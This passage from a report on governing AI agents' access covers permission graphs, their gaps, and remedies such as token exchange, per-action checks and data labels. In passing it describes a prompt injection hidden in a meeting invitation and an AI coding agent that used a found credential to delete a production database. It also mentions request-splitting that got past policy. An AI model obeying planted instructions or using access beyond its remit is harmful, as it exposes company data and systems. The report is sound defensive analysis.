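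The best-known tool of this kind is BloodHound, from the security firm SpecterOps. It was released in 2016 to show how an intruder could move through a Microsoft directory, and an extension called OpenGraph now lets other people add their own systems. *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (Kohler, 2026) argues for mapping these systems together, because the administrators of GitHub and Okta, a directory service, may each configure their own platform correctly while the connection between the two undermines both.

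Kohler also reports the published result closest to the constructed example. During early testing at one client, the tool found a path that let any employee with an Okta account take over critical code repositories in GitHub and powerful roles in the client's Amazon cloud. Nobody would deliberately give every employee that access, so this is strong evidence that large unapproved paths can exist between systems in a real company. The result comes from one unnamed client, though, and Kohler works for the vendor. The path also ended in software development systems and didn't involve billing or finance reports.

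The tools now cover some agents too. In July, SpecterOps (2026) announced support for Microsoft's Entra Agent ID so that security teams can look for indirect paths from Copilot agents to privileged access.

### What the graphs miss

Let Ê be the access that the graph finds, which may differ from the agent's true effective access E. The software flags Ê − A. It can then go wrong in two ways:

- Missed access: U − Ê
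- False alarms: Ê − (E ∪ A)

Missing connectors are the most obvious source of missed access. As of June 2026, SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* lists extensions for GitHub, the database products SQL Server and Snowflake, the password manager 1Password and many others, but none for a CRM, a billing system or a finance reporting product. Two open-source tools outside that list, NetSPI's ForceHound and *SFHound*, cover Salesforce. A company can also write its own connector for a billing product if it has someone who understands that product's permissions.

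Suppose the example company connects its CRM and directory to the governance software but not its billing and reporting systems. The graph then includes only the agent's access to accounts and opportunities, which somebody approved, so the software flags nothing. Adding only the billing system would reveal the agent's access to invoices, and removing the role mapping that grants this access would also cut off the rest of the path. A company that can add only one more connector might therefore do best to choose the unconnected system nearest to the agent.

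Data copies are harder to include, partly because tools like BloodHound come from the study of intruders. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), a collector for Amazon's cloud, produces 156 kinds of arrow, but the search for paths follows only 36 of them. The search stops at the right to decrypt data with a key, because reading data doesn't give an intruder a new position from which to act. That makes sense for finding ways to take over a company, but it doesn't help a company find out who can read its invoices, which a nightly job may copy from one system to the next. For that, the company needs an arrow for every copy and a record of what each copy contains. Otherwise the graph may show that an agent can open "Dataset 14" without showing that Dataset 14 holds unannounced revenue.

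Credentials in ordinary text are another gap, as Cloudflare's stolen support cases showed. The SecretHound extension, also in the library, adds arrows for passwords and keys that scanning software has found. Its makers tested it mostly on code repositories, so a key that a customer pasted into a support message may still go undetected.

People trying to keep a permissions graph small can leave out data they need. NetSPI says that skipping object permissions often shrinks ForceHound's graph by 90% or more. The smaller graph still works for finding accounts that could take over Salesforce. But object permissions determine which accounts can read customers, contacts and deals, so the sales manager can't use the smaller graph to answer her question about her agent.

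### False alarms

A graph that draws an arrow for every permission a policy grants will show paths that don't exist. SpecterOps gives the example of a role for installing software. One policy lets the role create small programs and run them with another role's permissions, which could make it an administrator. A second policy lists the most the role may do, and that list doesn't include using another role's permissions. The role can do only what both policies allow, so it can't become an administrator this way.

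The rules for combining policy documents also vary. In Amazon's S3 storage service, a request from within the same account succeeds if either the user's policy or the storage area's policy allows it. A request from another account succeeds only if both allow it. A connector that applies the wrong rule will show false access paths or miss real ones, and the same must be true of any billing product with complicated permissions.

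Some conditions depend on the moment of the request, such as whether the user has passed a second login check. The collector can't check these in advance, so AWSHound keeps any permission it can't rule out and ignores any prohibition it can't confirm. SpecterOps accepts that the resulting paths are hypothetical. But when a key policy is missing, the tool draws no arrow, which avoids false alarms but may hide a real path.

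Small errors add up along a path. If each arrow is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then a path of four arrows is correct with probability:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Nearly one in five such paths would be a false alarm. A security team could tolerate that with 20 paths to check, but with 2,000 it might stop reading the reports.

The most direct solution is to test the access. NetSPI acknowledges that Salesforce's recorded permissions don't always match what happens in practice, and ForceHound can check by trying to create and edit records. In its most aggressive mode, it also deletes an existing record of each type. Few companies would want that in a live CRM, let alone a billing system at the end of the month. Testing whether an agent can read something is safer and would usually be enough for a revenue dataset.

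### The case for better inventories and faster reviews

Many defenders of identity governance would say that companies need to use the existing process better more than they need a new kind of tool. Companies could list every agent, give each one an owner, and review its access when something changes rather than at the end of the quarter.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating the creation of an agent as a governance event, with its owner, purpose and permissions recorded whether it began as a formal project or a quick script. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever an agent's workflow changes substantially. Stone and colleagues want continuous monitoring, arguing that "a surface that changes daily cannot be audited quarterly".

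With an inventory, the billing owner would know whom to call about an unfamiliar account, and reviewers could check an agent's accounts together for segregation-of-duties conflicts. Reviewing access after each change would catch the nine days of billing access that a quarterly list has only a 10% chance of including.

When the sales agent is added to Sales Operations, whether anyone catches the problem depends on who receives the alert. If only the CRM owner receives it, she will see a sales agent joining a sales group and approve it, as before. If the owners of the billing and reporting systems also receive it, they can object before the agent reads anything. But to alert them, the company needs at least a simple access graph showing that the group leads to their systems. Microsoft partly acknowledges this by also advising companies to analyse the combined permissions that several reasonable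 roles give.

Faster reviews also create more work. If each of a company's 2,000 employees has one change of group or role a month, that produces about 95 events every working day. The reviewers in Baumer and colleagues' account already faced more entitlements than they could sensibly judge, and constant alerts could encourage them to approve everything. The software could show them only the changes that add something to E − A, but this again requires a graph.

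Defenders of ordinary governance are probably right that it could close most of the gap for role mappings and integration accounts, if the inventory records connections as well as accounts. Recording connections is a modest addition for a company with three systems and a few dozen mappings. Their case is weaker for data copies, because a new column in a nightly export can give every reader of a report more data without changing any account, group or role. An event-driven review would catch that only if someone had decided that editing an export counts as an access change.

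## Remedies proposed in 2025 and 2026

An access graph can show that the sales agent can read its company's revenue figures, but somebody still has to close the path or stop the agent from using it. Researchers and vendors proposed many ways to do this in 2025 and 2026, most of them based on five ideas. A company can clean up existing access before it connects an agent, give each agent its own identity, and limit an agent to what its user may do. It can also check every action against the task, and attach limits to the data so that they still apply after someone copies it.

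### What a remedy has to solve

Besides describing faults on a production platform, Tallam states the problem formally. The model treats a workflow as a graph of agent actions, with an arrow wherever data passes from one action to the next. A function auth(s, r, t) returns "allow" or "deny" for subject s, resource r and time t. A workflow can go wrong even if this function gives the right answer for every single access, and Tallam divides the reasons into three sub-problems:

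- **Transitive delegation.** A user gives a task to an agent, which gives part of it to another agent. Passing on everything the user may do gives the last agent too much, while relying on that agent's own permissions may leave it unable to finish. Authority should never grow along the chain, and it should be possible to withdraw it at any link.
- **Aggregation.** The user may not be entitled to a result that combines several sources, even if she may read each one.
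- **Validity over time.** Permissions can change while an agent is working. Checking them only at the start is simple, but the agent may go on reading after someone withdraws its access. Checking at each access avoids this but can stop a job halfway. Checking before delivery keeps the result from the user but wastes the work.

Correctly denying an agent access to a document can also mislead people. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks which liabilities could change a company's valuation. The agent that fetches documents can open the deal room but not the committee workspace that holds a memo on one such liability. If another agent then writes a summary that looks complete, the analyst may never learn that the most important document is missing.

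Tallam derives seven requirements from these sub-problems. Common integration practices break all of them.

| Requirement | A practice that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Agents have their own identities and bounded permissions | An agent runs on a broad account that an invoice job also uses |
| Delegation is explicit, bounded and on record | An agent uses the stored credentials of the person who built it |
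| The system checks permission at every retrieval | A nightly job reads the CRM, and nobody checks the copy's readers against the CRM |
| The company can forbid combinations of sources | Each system looks only at requests for its own data |
| One record covers the whole workflow | Each system keeps a separate log, often under the integration's name |
| The company chooses when to check permission | A token works until it expires because the vendor set it up that way |
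| The company can trace every result of a wrongful access | Nobody records which reports used a dataset |

The model takes the function auth as given, which is a serious limitation here. If a synchronisation has made the agent a billing viewer, auth returns "allow" for invoices. A system could arguably meet all seven requirements while the agent reads invoices that nobody meant it to see.

### Cleaning up access first

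The best argument for starting with a clean-up of permissions is that nobody can misuse a permission that has been removed. A clean-up protects the company against thieves and curious employees as well as agents, and it needs no new technology. In July 2026 Microsoft advised companies to spend the next 30 to 90 days listing their agents' identities and replacing broad roles with narrower ones before deploying more agents.

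For the sales agent, an administrator would start with the Sales Operations group and follow its links until she found the mapping to billing. She can't just delete the mapping, because six salespeople use it to check payments. She could instead move those six into a group called Payment Checks and map that group to billing in place of Sales Operations. The agent, which stays in Sales Operations, would lose access to the invoices, late payment reports and revenue figures. The six salespeople could still open the revenue dataset until somebody moved it or added a row filter.

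A clean-up can work on all four integration mechanisms. An administrator can narrow a role mapping or an integration account, revoke an old shared connection, and restore the row limits on a data copy. But she can fix only the problems she finds, and excess access tends to return. Zoho widened a role that its customers had already assigned, and Microsoft's option for repairing a broken CRM link can restore permissions that an administrator removed. A large company might still be cleaning up its old groups when its new groups need cleaning up too.

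A company needs to check only what the agent's account can reach, rather than clean up permissions everywhere, and check again when a group or mapping on that path changes. That seems manageable for an agent with one job, but much less so for an assistant that every employee uses. According to Microsoft, the quickest way to create a lasting risk is to give an agent an owner's or administrator's role to get a pilot working and never reduce it afterwards.

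### A separate identity, an owner and an expiry date

A company can't easily restrict an agent's permissions or shut it down if the agent shares an account with another process, such as a nightly invoice job. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named, accountable owner. The agent should keep this identity, but any extra permissions should expire. For example, an agent that normally has a minimal role might receive the right to edit records for one workflow and lose it when the workflow ends.

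*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, suggests four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Retiring an identity instead of deleting it preserves the records of what the agent did. The review also proposes requiring a new approval whenever an agent gets a new tool. An agent approved to read a calendar can do much more once it is connected to email, even if its code stays the same.

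Expiry dates might have prevented much of the Gainsight theft, in which some of the tokens dated from 2017. Separate identities also reduce the excess permissions that agents get from integration accounts and shared stored connections, because an agent no longer uses permissions meant for another program or person. Separate identities do little about excess permissions that come from role mappings or data copies. The sales agent, for example, had its own identity but still reached the revenue dataset through its group.

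People may also avoid registering their agents if it means weeks of forms. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that heavy governance leads people to create agents in secret, without any review. They propose making the official route the easier one, so that a developer who registers an agent soon gets a working credential with narrow permissions. Owners will also dislike expiry dates that stop a report at the end of the quarter. A warning a week before expiry would solve most of that problem, provided that the owner still works at the company and can respond.

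### Limiting the agent to what its user may do

The usual cure for a confused deputy, such as a billing link that reads invoices for anyone who asks, is to allow an agent only what three parties all permit:

K ∩ E(u) ∩ X

Workday's rule for delegate mode depends on K, what the agent may do, and E(u), what its user can reach. This proposal adds X, what the receiving system offers. An agent then can't read the payroll for an engineer, even if it can for the finance chief.

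The receiving system can apply this rule only if it can identify who is asking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users' own, and recommends delegation instead. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a program that impersonates a user looks exactly like her to the receiving system, while a program with delegated authority keeps its own identity and has a token showing that it is acting for her.

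Suppose Priya, the sales analyst, asks an agent to look something up in the billing system. Token exchange can work like this:

1. Priya signs in, and the agent's application receives a token that represents her.
2. The application sends this "subject token" to an authorisation server, along with an "actor token" that represents the agent. It also specifies the system and the scopes it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy.
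4. The server issues a new token for the billing system. Its "sub" field identifies Priya, and its "act" field identifies the agent.
5. The billing system reads both fields and decides whether to allow the request.

If the agent passes the work to another agent, the new token can preserve the history by nesting one "act" field inside another. But under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", so the receiving system must base its decision on the user and the latest agent. An auditor could see that a request had passed through three agents, but the billing system couldn't refuse it for that reason.

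In the standard, Jones and colleagues make the actor token optional, and an exchange without one results in impersonation. They also let the server's policy determine whether a token identifies both parties and which scopes it contains. Two companies using token exchange could therefore get very different protection.

### Grants between applications

Billing systems and CRMs usually have separate authorisation servers, each issuing tokens only for its own system. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes connecting them through the identity provider, the directory service that employees already use to sign in to both. The grant is abbreviated ID-JAG, and the overall method is known as Cross App Access.

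1. Priya signs in to the CRM through the identity provider.
2. The CRM sends proof of her sign-in to the identity provider and asks for a grant to use in the billing system.
3. The identity provider applies its policy and signs an ID-JAG, which identifies Priya, the application and the billing system's authorisation server. It can also list scopes.
4. The CRM presents the ID-JAG to that server.
5. The server applies its own policy and, if it accepts the grant, issues an access token.

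Priya doesn't see a consent screen in the billing system, so the company's administrators make the decision that employees otherwise make by clicking "Allow". The method also makes access paths easier to trace, because the identity provider takes part in every new grant and can record it. An ordinary OAuth link between two applications is invisible to the provider.

The field that identifies an agent is optional in this draft too. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the user and the agent across different kinds of token. A billing system might therefore receive a valid grant that doesn't mention the agent.

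### Okta's test on a finance server

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) compares two ways of connecting the same agent to a finance server. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools and data. It offered three scopes: reading your own salary, reading everyone's salary, and changing anyone's salary. A user's groups determined which scopes she could have.

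In one set-up, Okta registered the agent as a service app, the kind of identity ordinary software uses to connect to other software. The agent used token exchange to act for its user. In the other set-up, the agent had its own identity in the directory and used Cross App Access. Three users each made three requests, each for more than the one before.

| User and existing rights | Own salary | Own and everyone's salaries | The same, plus changing salaries |
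|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, an engineer, may read his own salary | Both set-ups grant it | Service app grants it, agent identity refuses | Service app grants it, agent identity refuses |
| Alice, a compensation planner, may read everyone's | Both grant it | Both grant it | Service app grants it, agent identity refuses |
| Bob, the finance chief, may read and change everyone's | Both grant it | Both grant it | Both grant it |

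The service app received all the access it requested. Charlie's agent received a token for the whole salary ledger, including the chief executive's pay, and then another that also let it change anyone's salary. The agent with its own identity was granted six of its nine requests and refused the three that exceeded its user's rights.

Okta sells the design that did better, and one of its employees helped write the draft standard behind it. The decoded tokens are still good evidence that the service app set-up was dangerous, but they are weaker evidence against token exchange in general, because Cross App Access is also built on token exchange. The service app's tokens identified Charlie as the user, so a server with a stricter policy could presumably have refused his request. The test is probably best understood as a comparison between a permissive configuration and a strict one.

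The strict one also relied heavily on the receiving system. When Charlie's agent asked for everyone's salaries, the identity provider issued an ID-JAG that included that scope, and the finance server's authorisation server then refused the request. A company that adopts Cross App Access but connects it to a billing system that honours every grant would still expose its ledger.

Okta compares its result with an incident at PocketOS, where an AI coding agent found a powerful, long-lived credential and used it to delete a production database within seconds. A delegation token would not have helped there unless somebody had also removed the old credential, because the agent could have used that credential without requesting a token.

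### When the user's own access is too wide

The intersection protects a company from an agent that can do more than its user. It can't correct the user's own access. The part that nobody approved is:

(K ∩ E(u) ∩ X) − A

If Priya's agent may also read invoices, her unapproved access to them is in all three sets, so the agent can use it. The same could happen in Okta's strict set-up. If a synchronisation added Charlie to the compensation planners by mistake, his agent would receive the whole ledger, using a token that correctly identified both Charlie and the agent.

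A dataset that has lost its row limits causes the same problem. If Keith, from Salesforce's example, opens the unfiltered sales targets through an agent, the intersection contains all six rows instead of just his own.

Keeping the agent's own permissions (K) narrow does help in these cases. If Priya's agent has no billing permissions of its own, it can't read invoices for her or anyone else. Companies that adopt delegation tokens should therefore limit the agent's own permissions as well, rather than rely on the user's access as the only limit. Delegation tokens can stop the excess access that comes from integration accounts and shared stored connections if the receiving system checks the user, but they don't fix role mappings that have already widened the user's access or data copies that have lost their access limits.

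The chain of tokens can also end too early. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that an agent may sign in properly to an MCP server, but the server must then sign in separately to Salesforce or another product, often through custom code. If that code uses an integration account, Salesforce checks that account's permissions, which recreates the confused deputy problem.

Some agents have no single user who can delegate permissions to them. An agent that chases late payments overnight acts for nobody in particular, and one that answers questions in a 40-person channel acts for people with different rights. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says that existing OAuth methods work well inside one company while the user is present, but less well for unattended agents, and that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a group. The practical solution for the overnight agent is its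 own account with narrow permissions. A cautious company could limit the channel agent to information that all 40 members may see, though the agent might then be able to answer few questions.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes adding delegation to a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. A delegation could, for example, expire after ten seconds or cover proposals but not budgets. Each further delegation would have to be narrower than the one before it. The paper supports the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large artificial sets of rules. Reusing existing rules saves a lot of work, but an agent inherits any mistakes in them.

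### Deciding at each action

Permissions describe what an account may do in general. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should also decide, each time an agent calls a tool, whether this particular call belongs to the task. For the sales agent, that could work as follows:

1. The head of sales operations asks for a weekly list of stalled deals.
2. The company records the limits of the task: read accounts and opportunities, and post to one channel.
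3. The agent proposes to open the revenue dataset.
4. A program outside the language model compares the proposal with the limits and refuses it, although the agent's account has access.
5. The program records the request and the refusal.

Let T be the set of actions within the task's limits. The agent can then carry out only the actions in E ∩ T. If T contains only approved actions, none of U remains. The method is appealing because it can block the use of all four mechanisms, even if nobody has found the path.

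Surapani and colleagues work through a case in which a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an attacker's request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up her salary and then to send an email. The system refuses both actions because they fall outside the task, so it does not have to recognise that the text in the invitation is malicious.

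A checking program placed close to the model has access to the task and what the agent has read, but an agent that reaches a tool by another route will bypass it. Nobody can bypass a check at the billing system, but that check may receive only a valid token and a request for an invoice. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

Some evidence suggests that such checks work. Tallam reports that a research system called PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. PCAS records how an agent's actions depend on one another and checks them against fixed rules. Commercial platforms do less. Amazon's Bedrock Agents checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role, but Surapani and colleagues found nothing in those permissions about the task or who requested it.

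A fair criticism is that this moves the difficulty into step 2. The task "Prepare a list of stalled deals" might reasonably include checking whether a customer has unpaid invoices. If the limits are too tight, the agent fails at useful work, and if they are too loose, it can read the revenue figures again. A person asked about every doubtful call ends up approving them all without reading them.

Surapani and colleagues propose requiring human approval only for the riskiest actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, while allowing low-risk reads and logging them. This would reduce the number of approval requests, but it might not protect the revenue figures, because opening a report looks like a low-risk read unless somebody has marked the report as sensitive. For an agent with one recurring job, it seems safer to list the sources it may read, which takes a few minutes.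 Nobody has a comparably simple solution for a general assistant, whose next task could be anything.

Limits can also disappear between the approval and the check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that only says the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would let the agent send anything to Bob. Their rule is that everything the credentials allow must fall within the approved policy:

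effects allowed by the credentials ⊆ effects allowed by the policy

The same thing happens when a manager approves "accounts and opportunities for the stalled deals list" but the CRM's only scope allows reading all its records.

Zhou and Zhang add that an agent's choice of plan affects how much access it needs. One plan for a report might process approved records locally, while another fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside service. Each permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, even though the task doesn't need it. An administrator who approves whatever the agent's plan requires could therefore grant far more access than the task needs. Quantity limits can also fail when an agent delegates work. If a user authorises one purchase and the agent hands the job to two others, each with a limit of one, the company can end up buying two.

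### Limits that travel with the data

Once the sales agent has read the revenue figures, access controls on the dataset no longer affect what it does with them. Some researchers therefore want to attach labels to data and carry them through each copy, calculation and summary. Let R(x) be the people who may read x. If an agent combines x and y, the readers of the result are:

R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose eight people in finance are allowed to read the revenue figures, and the same eight plus 40 salespeople are allowed to read the list of deals. Only those eight would be allowed to read a summary that uses both, so the system would refuse to post it in the sales channel, regardless of how the agent got the figures.

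Zhou and Zhang describe several systems of this kind, including CaMeL and Fides. CaMeL separates planning a task from processing data, and tracks where each value came from. Fides tracks labels for both confidentiality and trustworthiness as the agent works, and enforces rules based on them.

This is the only remedy that directly addresses existing copies of data. It does not stop a role mapping, an integration account or a shared connection from giving an agent access, though it can limit where the data goes next. But it works only if the labels are copied along with the data. A nightly job that drops the CRM's sharing rules would presumably drop its labels too, unless the CRM and the reporting tool used the same label format.

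Labels also tend to spread. A single figure from the revenue dataset could restrict a 30-page sales report to the finance team, and after a few months much of the company's writing might carry the strictest label. Researchers address this by letting authorised people or rules release restricted data. A company could also label only the few kinds of data that would do real damage if leaked. Unannounced revenue is a good candidate because its label can expire on the day of the announcement.

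Combining sources needs a further rule. If the 40 salespeople are allowed to read both invoices and deals, the formula lets them read a summary of the two, which could contain a good estimate of the quarter's revenue. To prevent this, somebody has to forbid the combination, and with 30 sources there are already 435 pairs to consider.

No existing method handles this well. Surapani and colleagues rated ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements similar to Tallam's. Limiting aggregation was the only requirement that none of the ten met more than partially. Two of the researchers rated the mechanisms independently and initially disagreed on nine of the 70 scores, so the broad pattern is probably sound. However, the ratings cover only the literature the team reviewed.

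Tallam also regards the general problem as unsolved. In one attack that Tallam cites, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts got around company policy in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. Tallam suggests recording which sources contributed to each result, tracking how results depend on one another, and forbidding particular combinations. A finance director could probably name the five or ten most worrying combinations, which would be a reasonable list to start with.

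### Withdrawing access from a fast agent

Suppose the finance director withdraws an agent's access to billing just after it has received a token that is valid for 60 minutes. Many systems check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. If the agent makes two calls a second, the number of calls it can still make is:

2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200

A clerk who opened an invoice every 30 seconds would open 120 in the same hour. The 7,200 is a maximum, and the average would be 3,600 if she withdrew access at a random moment. The one-hour token lifetime is realistic, since the service app's tokens in Okta's test lasted 60 minutes.

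Shorter-lived tokens reduce the number of calls an agent can make after losing its access. Jones and colleagues include an example token that lasts one minute, which would reduce the maximum to 120 calls, but the agent would have to request 60 times as many tokens as it would with hour-long ones. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead of the time. A token good for 100 calls allows at most 100 after the agent loses its access, however fast it works, while an hour-long token would allow 72,000 at 20 calls a second. Parakhin reports that counting uses reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120, though the receiving system needs a reliable count.

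Token exchange can add to the delay. The standard treats each exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens the server issued based on it. Ending Priya's session may leave her agent's billing token working.

Synchronisation can add much more. In the constructed example, a nightly job copies billing viewers into the reporting workspace. If an administrator removes the agent from billing just after the job has run, it stays in the workspace for another 24 hours and can obtain a fresh token just before the next run. With v calls a second, a synchronisation delay of D seconds and a token lifetime of L seconds, the maximum is:

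v × (D + L) = 2 × (86,400 + 3,600) = 180,000

When access passes through a synchronisation, the schedule is the first thing to fix, because a company that cut token lifetimes to one minute but left the nightly job unchanged would still allow almost 173,000 calls.

Some effects can't be reversed. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access stops future reads but doesn't remove what an agent has already stored, and doesn't necessarily cancel a request it has already submitted. It also can't recall information from people who have received it. If 40 salespeople have read the revenue figures, for example, the company needs legal help more than changes to their access.

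### Standards and official guidance

Companies have only part of a standard to follow. Token exchange is finished, but the other parts are still drafts. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has adopted the Cross App Access draft, whose May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November. AIMS and McGuinness's proposal for identifying agents are individual drafts. Surapani and colleagues consider AIMS the single document that addresses most of the problem, but no working group had adopted it by August.

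The July 2026 revision of MCP lets an agent start with narrow scopes and request more when a server refuses a call for lack of permission. This is a sensible default, but MCP's permission rules apply only between the agent's application and the MCP server, so they don't control what the server can reach in the CRM behind it. They also build on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in August.

NIST has so far offered a concept paper, according to Surapani and colleagues. In it, NIST identifies gaps in authentication, governance and proof of who did what, calls for logs that agents can't alter, and notes that companies didn't design their audit systems for chains of agents. These aims are useful, but they are too general for a billing manager to use when configuring a system.

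OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has a threat model for agentic AI. Ibrahim and Li report that the model divides attacks into six areas, including identity and authentication. They attribute the unauthorised access they study to agents having too much authority, which an attacker can exploit or the agent can misuse by mistake. The sales agent's case was a mistake, since nobody attacked it.

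| Remedy | Deployed | Draft | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up existing access | Ordinary administration tools, and access graphs for some systems | None needed | Little needed |
| Separate identity, owner and expiry | Agent identities in company directories, and short-lived tokens | AIMS | Identities that work across companies |
| Intersection of permissions | Token exchange, and products such as Okta's | Cross App Access, and McGuinness's format for identifying agents | Ibrahim and Li's overlay on existing rules |
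| Decision at each action | Checks of each call against an agent's role, and MCP's requests for extra scopes | No common standard for checks against a task | Checks against the limits of a task, as in PCAS |
| Limits that travel with data | Labels that restrict what an agent may open | No common standard for rules on combining sources | Tracking through an agent's work, as in CaMeL and Fides |
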